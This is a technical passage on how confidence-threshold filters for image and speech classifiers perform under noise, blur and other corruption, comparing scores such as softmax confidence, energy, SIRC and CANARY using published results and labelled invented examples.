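A classifier can still label a degraded input correctly, so a filter that rejected every foggy photograph would discard many correct predictions. The task in this section is therefore error detection, except in the speech tests below. For this task, the true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share of correct predictions that pass the threshold, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of wrong predictions that pass.

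### Why damaged inputs pass

Developers normally set the threshold on clean data, so damaged inputs don't affect it. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose a threshold that rejects a small share of the correct predictions on clean validation data, such as 1% or 10%.

Developers also design networks to be insensitive to minor damage. Pooling layers keep only a summary of each small area of an image, and many developers train on randomly altered copies of their images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used random crops and mirror images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and others add blur or noise. Light damage then barely changes the final-layer features, so the prediction stays correct and the confidence rightly stays high. Heavier damage can make the prediction wrong without lowering the confidence, because training on clean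 images never penalises high confidence on blurry ones.

The change in confidence depends on which details the damage removes. Suppose the pet classifier is given an image of a rabbit. The long ears add 5 to the logit for "rabbit", while the round face and the fur mostly raise the logit for "cat".

| Photograph of a rabbit | Logits for rabbit, cat, dog | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
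| Sharp | 6, 4, 0 | rabbit | 0.88 |
| All features half as strong | 3, 2, 0 | rabbit | 0.71 |
| Ears lost, the rest intact | 1, 4, 0 | cat | 0.94 |

Damage that weakens every feature equally lowers the classifier's confidence, so the filter rejects more inputs. Damage that hides only some features can raise confidence in the wrong class. Suppose a photograph shows an animal that has a catlike face but isn't a cat, and only its ears make that clear. If blur hides the ears but not the face, it removes the evidence against "cat" and leaves the evidence for it. A threshold of 0.90 could then reject the sharp photograph, which the classifier labels correctly, and accept the blurred one, which it labels incorrectly.

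Degrading images can raise the average confidence of wrong predictions as well as their number. On clean images, many errors are hard cases in which two classes have similar logits, so their confidence tends to be low. Degradation adds errors on images that were easy to classify when clean, and in these errors the wrong class's logit may be well above the others, which gives high confidence.

### An invented example

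The following numbers are invented. A system receives 10,000 clean inputs, and later 10,000 degraded ones, with the same threshold throughout.

| | Clean | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 9,500 | 7,500 |
| Correct predictions accepted | 9,120 (96%) | 6,900 (92%) |
| Wrong predictions | 500 | 2,500 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 250 (50%) | 1,625 (65%) |
| All inputs accepted | 9,370 (93.7%) | 8,525 (85.3%) |
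| Wrong share of accepted inputs | 2.7% | 19.1% |

The filter still accepts more than five inputs in six, but the number of accepted errors rose from 250 to 1,625. Most of this increase comes from the classifier, which makes five times as many errors. If the TAR and FAR had stayed at 96% and 50%, 14.8% of the accepted predictions would have been wrong. The changes in those rates add the other 4 points or so.

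On the degraded data, the filter still lowers the error rate from the 25% it would be without filtering. But an operator who chose the threshold because it kept the error rate below 3% now gets about seven times that rate.

### Speech with background noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested novelty detection with two speech recognisers, using recordings with the same kinds of noise as the novel inputs. The results for the two recognisers were very different.

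Both networks identified phones, the individual sounds of speech, in recordings from the TIMIT collection. Hendrycks and Gimpel added eight kinds of background noise, including airport, restaurant and train noise, at 30% volume. People could still hear the speakers clearly.

The first network was a recurrent network that transcribed recordings into sequences of phones. The noise more than doubled its edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct the output sequence. Softmax confidence separated noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of 98% to 100% for every kind of noise, and mean confidence on noisy speech was only 52% to 60%. The AUROC was 85% for recordings of Chinese.

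The second network was fully connected and labelled one short frame of sound at a time. Noise barely raised its error rate, from 29.69% of frames on clean speech to 30.43% on noisy speech. Softmax confidence averaged an AUROC of 80% across the eight noises and the Chinese speech, ranging from 68% for restaurant noise to 94% for the babble of voices.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a separate detector on the second network's internal features to distinguish clean speech from speech with artificial white, brown or pink noise. It averaged 97% on the same nine tests, although its training had included none of the test noises. The features evidently contained information about the noise that the softmax confidence did not reflect.

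Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the weaker softmax result to the small change in the error rate. That is plausible, but besides robustness to noise, the networks also differ in architecture and training method, and one predicts sequences while the other predicts single frames. For the recurrent network, Hendrycks and Gimpel also removed a "blank" output before computing the confidence, because the network predicts it with high confidence at most time steps.

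An AUROC of 80% is disappointing for novelty detection but may not be a problem for error detection. The second network labelled about 70% of the frames correctly with or without noise, and a filter should keep accepting those frames. The danger is that errors increase while confidence stays high, which did not happen with either network.

### Image corruption by type and severity

Researchers often study degraded inputs with a standard set of image corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Accuracy fell and calibration worsened as severity increased.

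They measured calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. The table gives the median of this average gap over the damaged versions, followed by the 75th percentile, both in percentage points. "Rescaled" means that they used temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, here chosen to give good calibration on clean data.

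| Test images | Ordinary network | Rescaled | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | 12.7; 28.8 | 4.9; 18.0 | 3.7; 11.0 |
| Damaged ImageNet | 10.2; 16.4 | 7.2; 12.9 | 3.2; 5.3 |

Rescaling worked well on clean and lightly damaged images, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew considerably at higher severities. A developer who checks on clean data that 0.90 confidence means 90% accuracy cannot assume that it still does after the camera deteriorates. The measure counts confidence that is too low the same as confidence that is too high, so it doesn't directly give the number of accepted errors.

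Ovadia and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that predicts clicks on ads. They replaced values in the data with random ones to imitate category codes that appear and disappear over time. Rescaling the logits on clean data raised the median gap slightly, from 9.7 points in the ordinary network to 11.3.

Jaeger and colleagues measured accepted errors more directly. For 15 corruptions at five severities, they computed the error rate among accepted inputs at every possible threshold and averaged the results. The transformer in the table was pre-trained on ImageNet.

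| Network and data | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.10% | 0.98% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 28.9% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 6.9% |

The transformer let through far fewer errors, but its average still rose tenfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on CIFAR-100. Corruption causes more errors and can also make confidence worse at separating them from correct predictions, and these averages reflect both effects. Other scores offered little improvement. On the corrupted images, softmax confidence, or a version averaged over 50 randomised passes through the network, was always among the best. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, with 1.6% for the transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10.

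Saturation affects the transformer, although it did not worsen results in Pearce and colleagues' ResNet18 tests. Jaeger and colleagues avoided it by using 64-bit numbers. With the usual 32 bits, the clean CIFAR-10 figure rises from 0.10% to 0.35%, so the rounding seems to matter mainly for very confident networks.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the filter's performance separately from the classifier's accuracy, using 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks and 19 corruptions. Softmax confidence distinguished correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 92.0% on clean images and 83.5% on corrupted ones. So on corrupted images the classifier makes more errors, and the filter is also worse at detecting them.

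Noise was the most misleading kind of damage: on average, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. The logit margin (the highest logit minus the second highest) detects errors on clean images about as well as softmax confidence does, but under noise its AUROC was only 75.3%.

Kalita and Singh also found evidence that some of the misleading cues come from the noise. They blurred each noisy image slightly and scored it by how much the prediction and its confidence changed. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. The score had an AUROC of 87.8%.

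However, the blur score is hard to use as a general fix. Kalita and Singh combined confidence with six such checks, including blur, and fitted the combination on labelled examples. When the examples had the same corruption as the test images, AUROC under noise rose by 13 points. When they came only from other families of corruption, the gain was 0.2 points, and on blurred images the combination scored 4.6 points lower than confidence alone.

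The 14 networks in this corruption test are small convolutional designs, mostly several years old, and none is a transformer. Jaeger and colleagues' results for their transformer suggest that a better network makes fewer errors on damaged images, but they don't include the transformer's AUROC on those images.

Deliberate changes to an image can make confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh altered images by at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, choosing changes that pushed the network towards a wrong class. On a mixture of clean and altered images, softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 32%, so wrong predictions usually scored higher than correct ones. Ordinary corruption, such as noise from a worn sensor, isn't chosen to mislead the network, which helps explain why confidence remains informative under it.

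### When the filter rejects more

Confidence often falls on damaged images, and the filter rejects more of them, as it should. Weiss and Tonella set thresholds on clean data and applied them to clean and corrupted test sets. In the table, "mild" thresholds reject about 1% of correct predictions on clean data, and "strict" ones reject about 10%. The ImageNet figures are averages over eight EfficientNet classifiers.

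| Data and threshold | Accuracy without filter, clean → corrupted | Acceptance rate, clean → corrupted | Wrong share of accepted, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mild | 74% → 50% | 95% → 79% | 23% → 39% |
| ImageNet, strict | 74% → 50% | 79% → 54% | 16% → 25% |
| Handwritten digits, mild | 97% → 76% | 98% → 82% | 3% → 15% |
| Handwritten digits, strict | 97% → 76% | 88% → 49% | 0% → 4% |
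| Traffic signs, strict | 79% → 78% | 74% → 70% | 4% → 3% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the FAR. With the mild threshold on ImageNet, the filter accepted about 84% of wrong predictions on clean images but only 62% on corrupted ones. In the invented example, by contrast, the FAR rose from 50% to 65%. Although the FAR fell on ImageNet, the filter let more errors through, and the wrong share of accepted predictions rose from 23% to 39%, because the classifier made almost twice as many errors on corrupted images.

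The strict threshold did better. Out of every 10,000 ImageNet pictures, it accepted roughly 1,300 wrong predictions before the corruption and 1,350 after. The share of accepted predictions that were wrong still rose, because the number of correct predictions it accepted fell from about 6,600 to 4,050.

An operator cannot always reach a low FAR by raising the threshold. *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing* (Bakhshi Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen, 2021) tested a softmax filter on blurred, noisy, darkened, brightened and partly covered images, including some from new classes. Many wrong predictions had confidences so close to 1 that the filter could not reach a low FAR without rejecting everything.

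### The acceptance rate as an alarm

The acceptance rate can be measured without labels, so it could serve as an alarm. In Weiss and Tonella's tests, it fell sharply when the classifier's accuracy did and changed little on the traffic signs, where accuracy barely changed. Kalita and Singh tried an alarm based on softmax confidence, choosing its trigger level on some corruptions and testing it on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on shifted and unshifted data, was 94%.

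In the invented example, the rate drops by 8.4 points. Chance alone would move it by only about a quarter of a point in a batch of 10,000 inputs, so an operator who knows the normal rate would notice. But the drop doesn't show how serious the problem is. The acceptance rate mixes the TAR and the FAR in the same way as in novelty detection, with the share of wrong predictions in place of the share of novel inputs. More invented cases, again with 10,000 inputs each, show how little it fixes:

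| Case | Accuracy | TAR | FAR | Acceptance rate | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95% | 96% | 50% | 93.7% | 2.7% |
| Damage with many errors | 75% | 92% | 65% | 85.3% | 19.1% |
| Harmless loss of confidence | 95% | 88% | 33% | 85.3% | 1.9% |
| Damage without an alarm | 75% | 96% | 86.8% | 93.7% | 23.2% |

The second and third cases have the same acceptance rate, but one has ten times as many errors among the accepted inputs. Some changes in confidence are harmless. In the second speech recogniser, babble lowered confidence enough to give an AUROC of 94%, although the average error over all the noises hardly changed.

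In the last case, the acceptance rate is normal, but almost a quarter of the accepted predictions are wrong. A fall in the acceptance rate is a good reason to inspect the data, but a steady rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Monitoring the rate is least reliable when the damage raises confidence, as noise did in Kalita and Singh's tests.

### Predicting accuracy from the share above a threshold

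In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used the share of inputs whose confidence is above a threshold to estimate accuracy. Their method, average thresholded confidence, needs labels only for clean validation data. Its threshold can differ from the filter's.

Suppose the classifier gets 500 of 10,000 validation inputs wrong. The method sets a threshold so that exactly 500 inputs fall below it. Only the counts must match, so these need not be the 500 inputs the classifier got wrong. If 1,800 of 10,000 new, unlabelled inputs fall below the same threshold, the method predicts an error rate of 18%.

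To see when this works, split both quantities into two parts:

share below the threshold = correct and below + wrong and below

error rate = wrong and above + wrong and below

The share of inputs below the threshold equals the error rate when as many inputs are correct but below the threshold as are wrong but above it. The method chooses a threshold that makes these two groups equal in size on clean data, and its prediction for degraded data is accurate if they remain equal there.

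The cancellation can fail, as in this example, which again uses invented numbers. On clean data, 285 correct predictions fall below the threshold and 285 wrong ones lie above it, so they cancel. On degraded data, 375 of the 7,500 correct predictions fall below the threshold, while 1,750 of the 2,500 wrong ones lie above it. Adding the other 750 wrong predictions to the 375 correct ones puts 1,125 of the 10,000 inputs below the threshold. The method therefore predicts an error rate of about 11%, but the true rate is 25%.

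In practice, the method did much better than this on most ordinary corruptions. Garg and colleagues compared it with using the mean confidence as the predicted accuracy, after rescaling the logits on clean data. The table gives the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shifted data | Mean confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 4.3 |
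| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 17 groups of living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| 17 groups of living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| 26 groups of objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| 26 groups of objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 20.1 |

Kalita and Singh got a similar result on their own corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with an average difference of 4.9 points for thresholded confidence and 9.1 for mean confidence.

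The lower four rows come from tests in which each class covers several kinds of animal or object. The "new kinds", such as an unfamiliar breed in the class "dog", belong to a known class but were missing from the training data. The method was still better than the alternative in these tests, but a prediction that is wrong by 14 or 20 points isn't much use for deciding whether to keep a system running.

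Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier with two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that only tends to accompany it. Their method estimated accuracy correctly when the second feature became less reliable, but overestimated it when the strongest values of the first feature disappeared. A fogged lens could plausibly cause the same overestimate by weakening the details that best identify an object.

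It has been proved that, without labels, no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, because different situations can produce identical scores. Adjusting a threshold without labels is difficult for the same reason.

Plausible assumptions can also lead to different accuracy estimates. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of cats and 30% of rabbits as "cat". In training, when the two animals were equally common, it returned "cat" 60% of the time and its overall accuracy was 80%. Now it returns "cat" 78% of the time. Perhaps cats now make up 80% of the photographs, and its accuracy has risen to 86%. Or perhaps each answer is as reliable as before, with "cat" right 75% of the time and "rabbit" 87.5%, which makes its accuracy about 78%. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without true labels for the new photographs.

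### Labelling a sample of accepted inputs

The operator most needs to know what share of the accepted predictions are wrong, and even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy would not provide this. In the alarm table, two cases have an accuracy of 75%, but 19.1% of accepted predictions are wrong in one and 23.2% in the other. Labelling a random sample of accepted inputs is a direct way to measure this share.

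The sample can be small if degradation raises the error rate sharply. In the example, about 5 of 200 accepted inputs would be wrong on the clean data and about 38 on the degraded data, a difference far too large to be chance. To reliably detect a smaller change, such as a rise in the error rate from 2.7% to 4%, the operator would need a sample of roughly 3,000.

Labels for rejected inputs are often easier to get, because many systems already send those inputs to a person. But these labels cannot replace the sample of accepted inputs. In the example, the share of rejected predictions that are wrong rises from 40% to 59%, which suggests that something has changed but does not measure the errors among accepted predictions. Vishwakarma and colleagues' method for controlling novel inputs includes a random sample of accepted inputs for the same reason.

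Garg and colleagues consider labelling too expensive in many applications, especially when the data keep changing and old labels soon become outdated. The cost varies a great deal, since almost anyone can check 200 photographs of pets, but 200 medical scans need a specialist. An operator could reduce the work by labelling more only when the acceptance rate or thresholded confidence changes, while still labelling a small regular sample in case errors rise without changing either measure.

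The operator can also use the labels to check how much a higher threshold would help, since every input that would pass it has already passed the current one. With 200 labelled inputs, the operator can count the errors that would remain at 0.95 or 0.99 and the correct predictions that would be rejected. If most of the errors score above 0.99, raising the threshold will mainly reject correct predictions.

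## Tests of better thresholds and better scores

An operator who has labels for a sample of accepted inputs can check how a different threshold would perform on current data. These labels don't exist before deployment, so developers have to choose the threshold using the data they have. They can also replace softmax confidence with another score or retrain the classifier. Some of these remedies improve novelty detection but make error detection worse.

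### Choosing a threshold with and without knowing the threat

Dang and colleagues measured how much it helps error detection to know in advance what will go wrong. They built 24 filters from three image datasets, two networks per dataset and four scores: softmax confidence, energy (explained below), the Mahalanobis distance, and a check of whether an input's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. They tested each filter against nine threats: three collections of images from new classes, three kinds of damage (brightening, pixelation and blur) and three attacks that alter images to cause errors.

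For each filter and threat, the threshold was tuned on four sets of labelled images, for a total of 864 experiments. One set held only familiar images. The other three also included the threat used in the test, the other eight threats, or all nine. Each test then used a single threat and familiar images that had not been used for tuning.

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1, a common measure that is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected predictions that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong predictions that the filter rejects). In 116 of the 864 experiments, the resulting filter rejected every test input. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions in the tuning sets. Suppose 80% of the tuning predictions are wrong, which can happen when attacks and new classes dominate the set. Rejecting everything then gives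 an F1 of 0.89, while a useful filter that accepts 80% of right predictions (TAR) and 20% of wrong ones (FAR) gets only 0.86.

They tried two repairs. One was to repeat examples of the rarer kind until the tuning set was roughly balanced. The other was to maximise a different measure, the geometric mean

√(TAR · (1 − FAR))

which is zero for a filter that rejects everything.

The best thresholds came from tuning on familiar images plus examples of the threat used in the test. Adding examples of the other eight threats removed this advantage, and the results were then statistically no better than if the relevant threat had been left out. Dang and colleagues think the other examples dilute the useful ones. When the threat was not known in advance, the best choice was to tune on familiar images alone with the geometric mean. Adding a broad collection of other threats gave a worse geometric mean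 and no better F1.

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, did worse than a tuned one on both measures. This partly follows from how the measures are defined, since both can improve when a threshold rejects more correct predictions but also catches more errors. An operator who wants to avoid rejections may still prefer the 95% threshold.

Dang and colleagues pooled the four scores in their statistical tests, so the results don't show whether softmax confidence behaves differently from the others. The tests also compare ranks, so they don't measure the size of the differences. In one example of these differences, the filter uses the Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 network against an attack, and the AUROC is 84.8% in every row.

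| Tuning images | TAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 68.1% | 9.1% |
| Familiar and the same attack | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Familiar and the other eight threats | 84.3% | 38.7% |

The choice of tuning images changed the FAR fourfold, with the same score and AUROC. Dang and colleagues picked this example for its large variation, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

### Accuracy at a threshold fixed before the test

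Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues object in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024) that AUROC gives an engineer no threshold to use. They fix the threshold, then count correct decisions. A decision is correct if the filter accepts an image from a familiar class that the network labels correctly, or rejects an image from a new class.

The researchers chose each threshold on 10,000 familiar images and about 9,800 images of new classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. They then applied it to seven other collections of new-class images, using two recent ImageNet networks. Softmax confidence led to the correct decision for 72% to 82% of the images. It did better than the maximum logit in 13 of the 14 tests.

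The standard metrics gave different results. On one of the two networks, ConvNeXtV2-H, the maximum logit had a lower FAR at 95% TAR on all seven collections, yet it made fewer correct decisions on six of them. FAR at 95% TAR rewards a score for accepting any familiar image, even one the network misclassifies. Operational accuracy counts a misclassified image as a mistake whether or not the filter accepts it. The two measures also use different thresholds.

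Cruz and colleagues' own score, PostMax, divides the highest logit by the magnitude of the feature vector and converts the result into a probability. The conversion keeps the inputs in the same order, so any improvement in ranking comes from the division. PostMax did best in all 14 tests, with 73% to 86% of decisions correct. But when Cruz and colleagues chose the threshold on easier new classes and tested it on new classes that resemble ImageNet's, PostMax fell to 63% and 65% on the two networks, while softmax confidence got 67% on both.

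A threshold's accuracy also depends on the share of novel inputs. One of the seven collections has 50,000 novel images, against 10,000 familiar ones. If every image counts equally, as in most of the experiments, rejecting everything would be correct 83% of the time, and no score tested reached 82%. The thresholds were chosen on a nearly even mix of novel and familiar images, which makes them too low when five in six inputs are novel.

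### Dividing the logits by a temperature

A new threshold selects another point on the same ROC curve. To get a better curve, developers need a score that puts the inputs in a better order. The smallest change is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. If v₁ is the highest logit, the confidence becomes

exp(v₁/T) / (exp(v₁/T) + exp(v₂/T) + … + exp(vₙ/T))

Developers choose the temperature T on labelled familiar data so that confidence matches accuracy. Most need a T above 1, because their networks are overconfident. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94 with T = 1 and 0.74 with T = 2.

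This calibration doesn't carry over to novel inputs. Suppose predictions on familiar pets with these logits are right 74% of the time. A photograph of a car with the same logits also gets a confidence of 0.74, although none of the model's labels is correct for it. No temperature can fix this, because confidence with three classes can't go below one third. Degraded inputs can have correct labels, but in tests by Ovadia and colleagues, models calibrated on clean data were poorly calibrated on heavily damaged images.

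If the operator keeps the threshold at 0.90, a higher temperature will lower both the FAR and the TAR. Raising the threshold would have much of the same effect.

Many people assume that temperature scaling never changes the ranking of inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) come close to this view in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. They compare real filters with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. With the ideal filter, a classifier with 80% accuracy could accept 80% of its inputs without error. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but did not bring the ranking closer to this ideal, while scores that drew on more of the network's features did bring it closer.

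As a general rule, however, the claim holds only for two classes. Confidence then depends on the gap between the two logits alone, and a wider gap means higher confidence at any temperature. With more classes the order can change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes:

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
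|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

Image A ranks first at T = 1, but B overtakes it at T = 0.3, and at T = 3 B drops to last place. At low temperatures, the confidence depends mostly on the lead over the strongest rival. Image A has a close rival and B does not. At high temperatures all the rivals count. For a large T, exp(v/T) is roughly 1 + v/T, which gives

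confidence ≈ (1/n) · (1 + (v₁ − average logit)/T)

so the filter in effect ranks inputs by how far the highest logit exceeds the average.

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the effect of raising the temperature T in ten predictive-coding networks, which are trained differently from ordinary networks. The AUROC for error detection fell from 84.1% at T = 1 to 78.9% at T of about 15. It levelled off at about 78.4% as T approached 30, as expected if the ranking settles into an order based on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit.

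### Other scores from the same logits

Softmax confidence discards the overall level of the logits, so several scores put it back. The maximum logit is v₁ itself. Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

energy score = log(exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ))

LogitGap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, is the average lead of the highest logit over the others:

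LogitGap = ((v₁ − v₂) + (v₁ − v₃) + … + (v₁ − vₙ)) / (n − 1)

The table applies all four scores to three sets of logits.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 | 3.5 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.07 | 3.5 |
| 4, 3.9, 0 | 0.52 | 4 | 4.65 | 2.05 |

The maximum logit and the energy score separate the first two inputs, which have the same softmax confidence. This helps detect novel inputs if they tend to have weak logits for every class. The third input is nearly a tie between two classes, so its predicted label has a high risk of being wrong. Softmax confidence drops sharply for this input, but the maximum logit stays at 4 and the energy score rises. These two scores can therefore improve novelty detection but make error detection worse.

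LogitGap, like softmax, depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't restore their overall level. But it gives more weight to the lower-ranked logits, which have little influence on the softmax when one class is far ahead. Liang and colleagues observed that novel images tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the remaining classes. They average over only the highest-ranked logits in practice, for instance the top 20%, because the least likely classes add mostly noise.

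They also proved that LogitGap has a FAR no higher than that of softmax confidence once the temperature T exceeds 2(n − 1), or 1,998 for ImageNet. The theorem does not apply to an ordinary filter, where T is 1. At very high temperatures, softmax confidence also ranks inputs by the top logit's lead over the average, so the two scores should perform almost equally.

ODIN, from the 2017 paper *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combines a high temperature with a small change to the image:

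changed image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the log confidence with respect to x)

ODIN shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence, then takes the softmax confidence of the changed image as its score. This adds information about how the network responds around the input, where confidence should rise more for familiar images than for novel ones. The method requires an extra backward pass through the network.

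Liang and colleagues compared these scores on a CIFAR-10 network with six novel datasets. The figures are averages.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 37.2% | 89.8% |
| Maximum logit | 48.2% | 89.9% |
| Energy | 48.3% | 90.0% |
| ODIN | 63.8% | 86.3% |
| LogitGap | 34.9% | 90.6% |

They define FPR95 as the false acceptance rate at a 95% true acceptance rate. But their softmax figures match the OpenOOD results that Park and colleagues list, which use the reverse definition, so the column probably shows the share of familiar images rejected. Lower figures are better under both definitions.

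LogitGap improved the results slightly, by 2.3 points of FPR95 and 0.8 points of AUROC. With CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, it raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 77.2% to 79.4%. The maximum logit and energy barely changed the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and made FPR95 much worse. ODIN did worst overall, although it had the highest AUROC of the five methods on handwritten digits (95.2%). *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites an older comparison that ranked ODIN first on ImageNet, so the order of these methods depends heavily on the test.

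The same score can help with some novel images and hurt with others, even on one network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues report results for the maximum logit on an ImageNet ResNet-50. At 95% TAR, this score lowered the FAR on texture images from 66.2% to 54.4%, left it nearly unchanged on plants and animals, and raised it from 77.4% to 80.4% on ImageNet-OOD.

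Xia and Bouganis tested how well each score rejects new-class images and, separately, wrong predictions on familiar images. They used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and set each threshold to accept 95% of the correct predictions on familiar images. Energy accepted 35.3% of new-class images, compared with 43.3% for softmax confidence, but it accepted 69.8% of wrong predictions on familiar images, compared with 52.1%. Whether energy is the better choice depends on how many of the inputs are novel. If 19% of familiar predictions are wrong, as in this network, and 2% of all inputs come from new classes, switching to energy lets through about 330 more errors on familiar images and 16 fewer new-class images per 10,000 inputs.

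### Distances between features

The final-layer features contain information that the logits lack, and several scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. For a feature vector z, the Mahalanobis score finds the class whose average μ is nearest in terms of

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ describes how the training features vary around their class averages. Another common score is the distance to the nearest training examples.

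Unlike softmax confidence, these scores can detect an input that lies far from the training data on the confident side of a decision boundary. Overlapping features and irrelevant feature directions still cause errors.

Li and colleagues summed the normalised Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence, the simplest way to combine a distance with confidence so that each could offset the other's weaknesses. The sum helped some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

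Xia and Bouganis designed a combination, called SIRC, that should leave error detection intact. It starts from softmax confidence S₁ and brings in a feature score S₂ only when S₂ is unusually low:

SIRC = −(1 − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

One choice for S₂ measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, with a minus sign so that unusual features score low. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar inputs, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. For typical features, the second bracket is about 1.05, so the ranking follows softmax confidence. If S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is about 8.4, and an input with a confidence of 0.98 gets the same score as one with typical features and a confidence of 0.84.

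In the same ResNet-50 tests, SIRC accepted 35.0% of new-class images, about as few as energy, and 52.1% of wrong predictions, the same as softmax confidence. Unlike energy, it therefore accepted fewer new-class images than softmax confidence without accepting more wrong predictions. The gain on novel images averaged 8.3 points but varied widely between kinds of image. The share of random-noise images accepted fell from 56.8% with softmax confidence to 11.0% with SIRC, and the share of textures fell from 36.6% to 19.8%. Without the noise images, the average gain would be 3.6 points. On new classes similar to the known ones, which are the hardest to detect, SIRC accepted 60.0% and softmax confidence 59.7%.

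### CANARY and the unused feature directions

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, look for feature information that improves error detection. They start with a geometric argument about ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 768 final-layer features. Softmax confidence reduces these 768 numbers to one. At any point in the feature space, confidence rises fastest in one direction, the gradient. A small step in any of the 767 independent directions at right angles to the gradient leaves the confidence practically unchanged.

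The argument holds only for small changes around a given input, because the gradient points in different directions for different inputs and a large step can change the confidence even if a tiny one does not. It also applies to any smooth score that reduces the features to a single number, including energy. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, the argument shows only where additional information would have to lie, so they had to test whether any of it helps to predict errors.

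Most of what the researchers tried added little. Comparing an input with its predicted class instead of with all the training data raised a distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence. They conclude that confidence already reflects how well the features separate the classes, and that the remaining useful information lies in directions along which the training features vary little.

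Their method, CANARY, uses those directions and needs no retraining:

1. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. For ViT-B/16 this leaves 256.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. It converts both the distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, with low percentiles for unusual distances and low confidence.
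4. It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight of 0.70 to 0.95 on confidence. Clean validation data determine the weight.

Confidence therefore affects CANARY's ranking much more than distance does. With a weight of 0.9, an image with median confidence and a distance in the most unusual 1% ranks the same as an image with a typical distance and a confidence at about the 32nd percentile.

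Shin and Kim tested each of five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted versions of the data, for a total of 385 settings. Seventy-five of the versions come from 15 corruptions at five severities. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. The table gives the mean AUROC for error detection on three of the networks.

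| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Maximum logit | 80.2% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Energy | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| SIRC | 84.7% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

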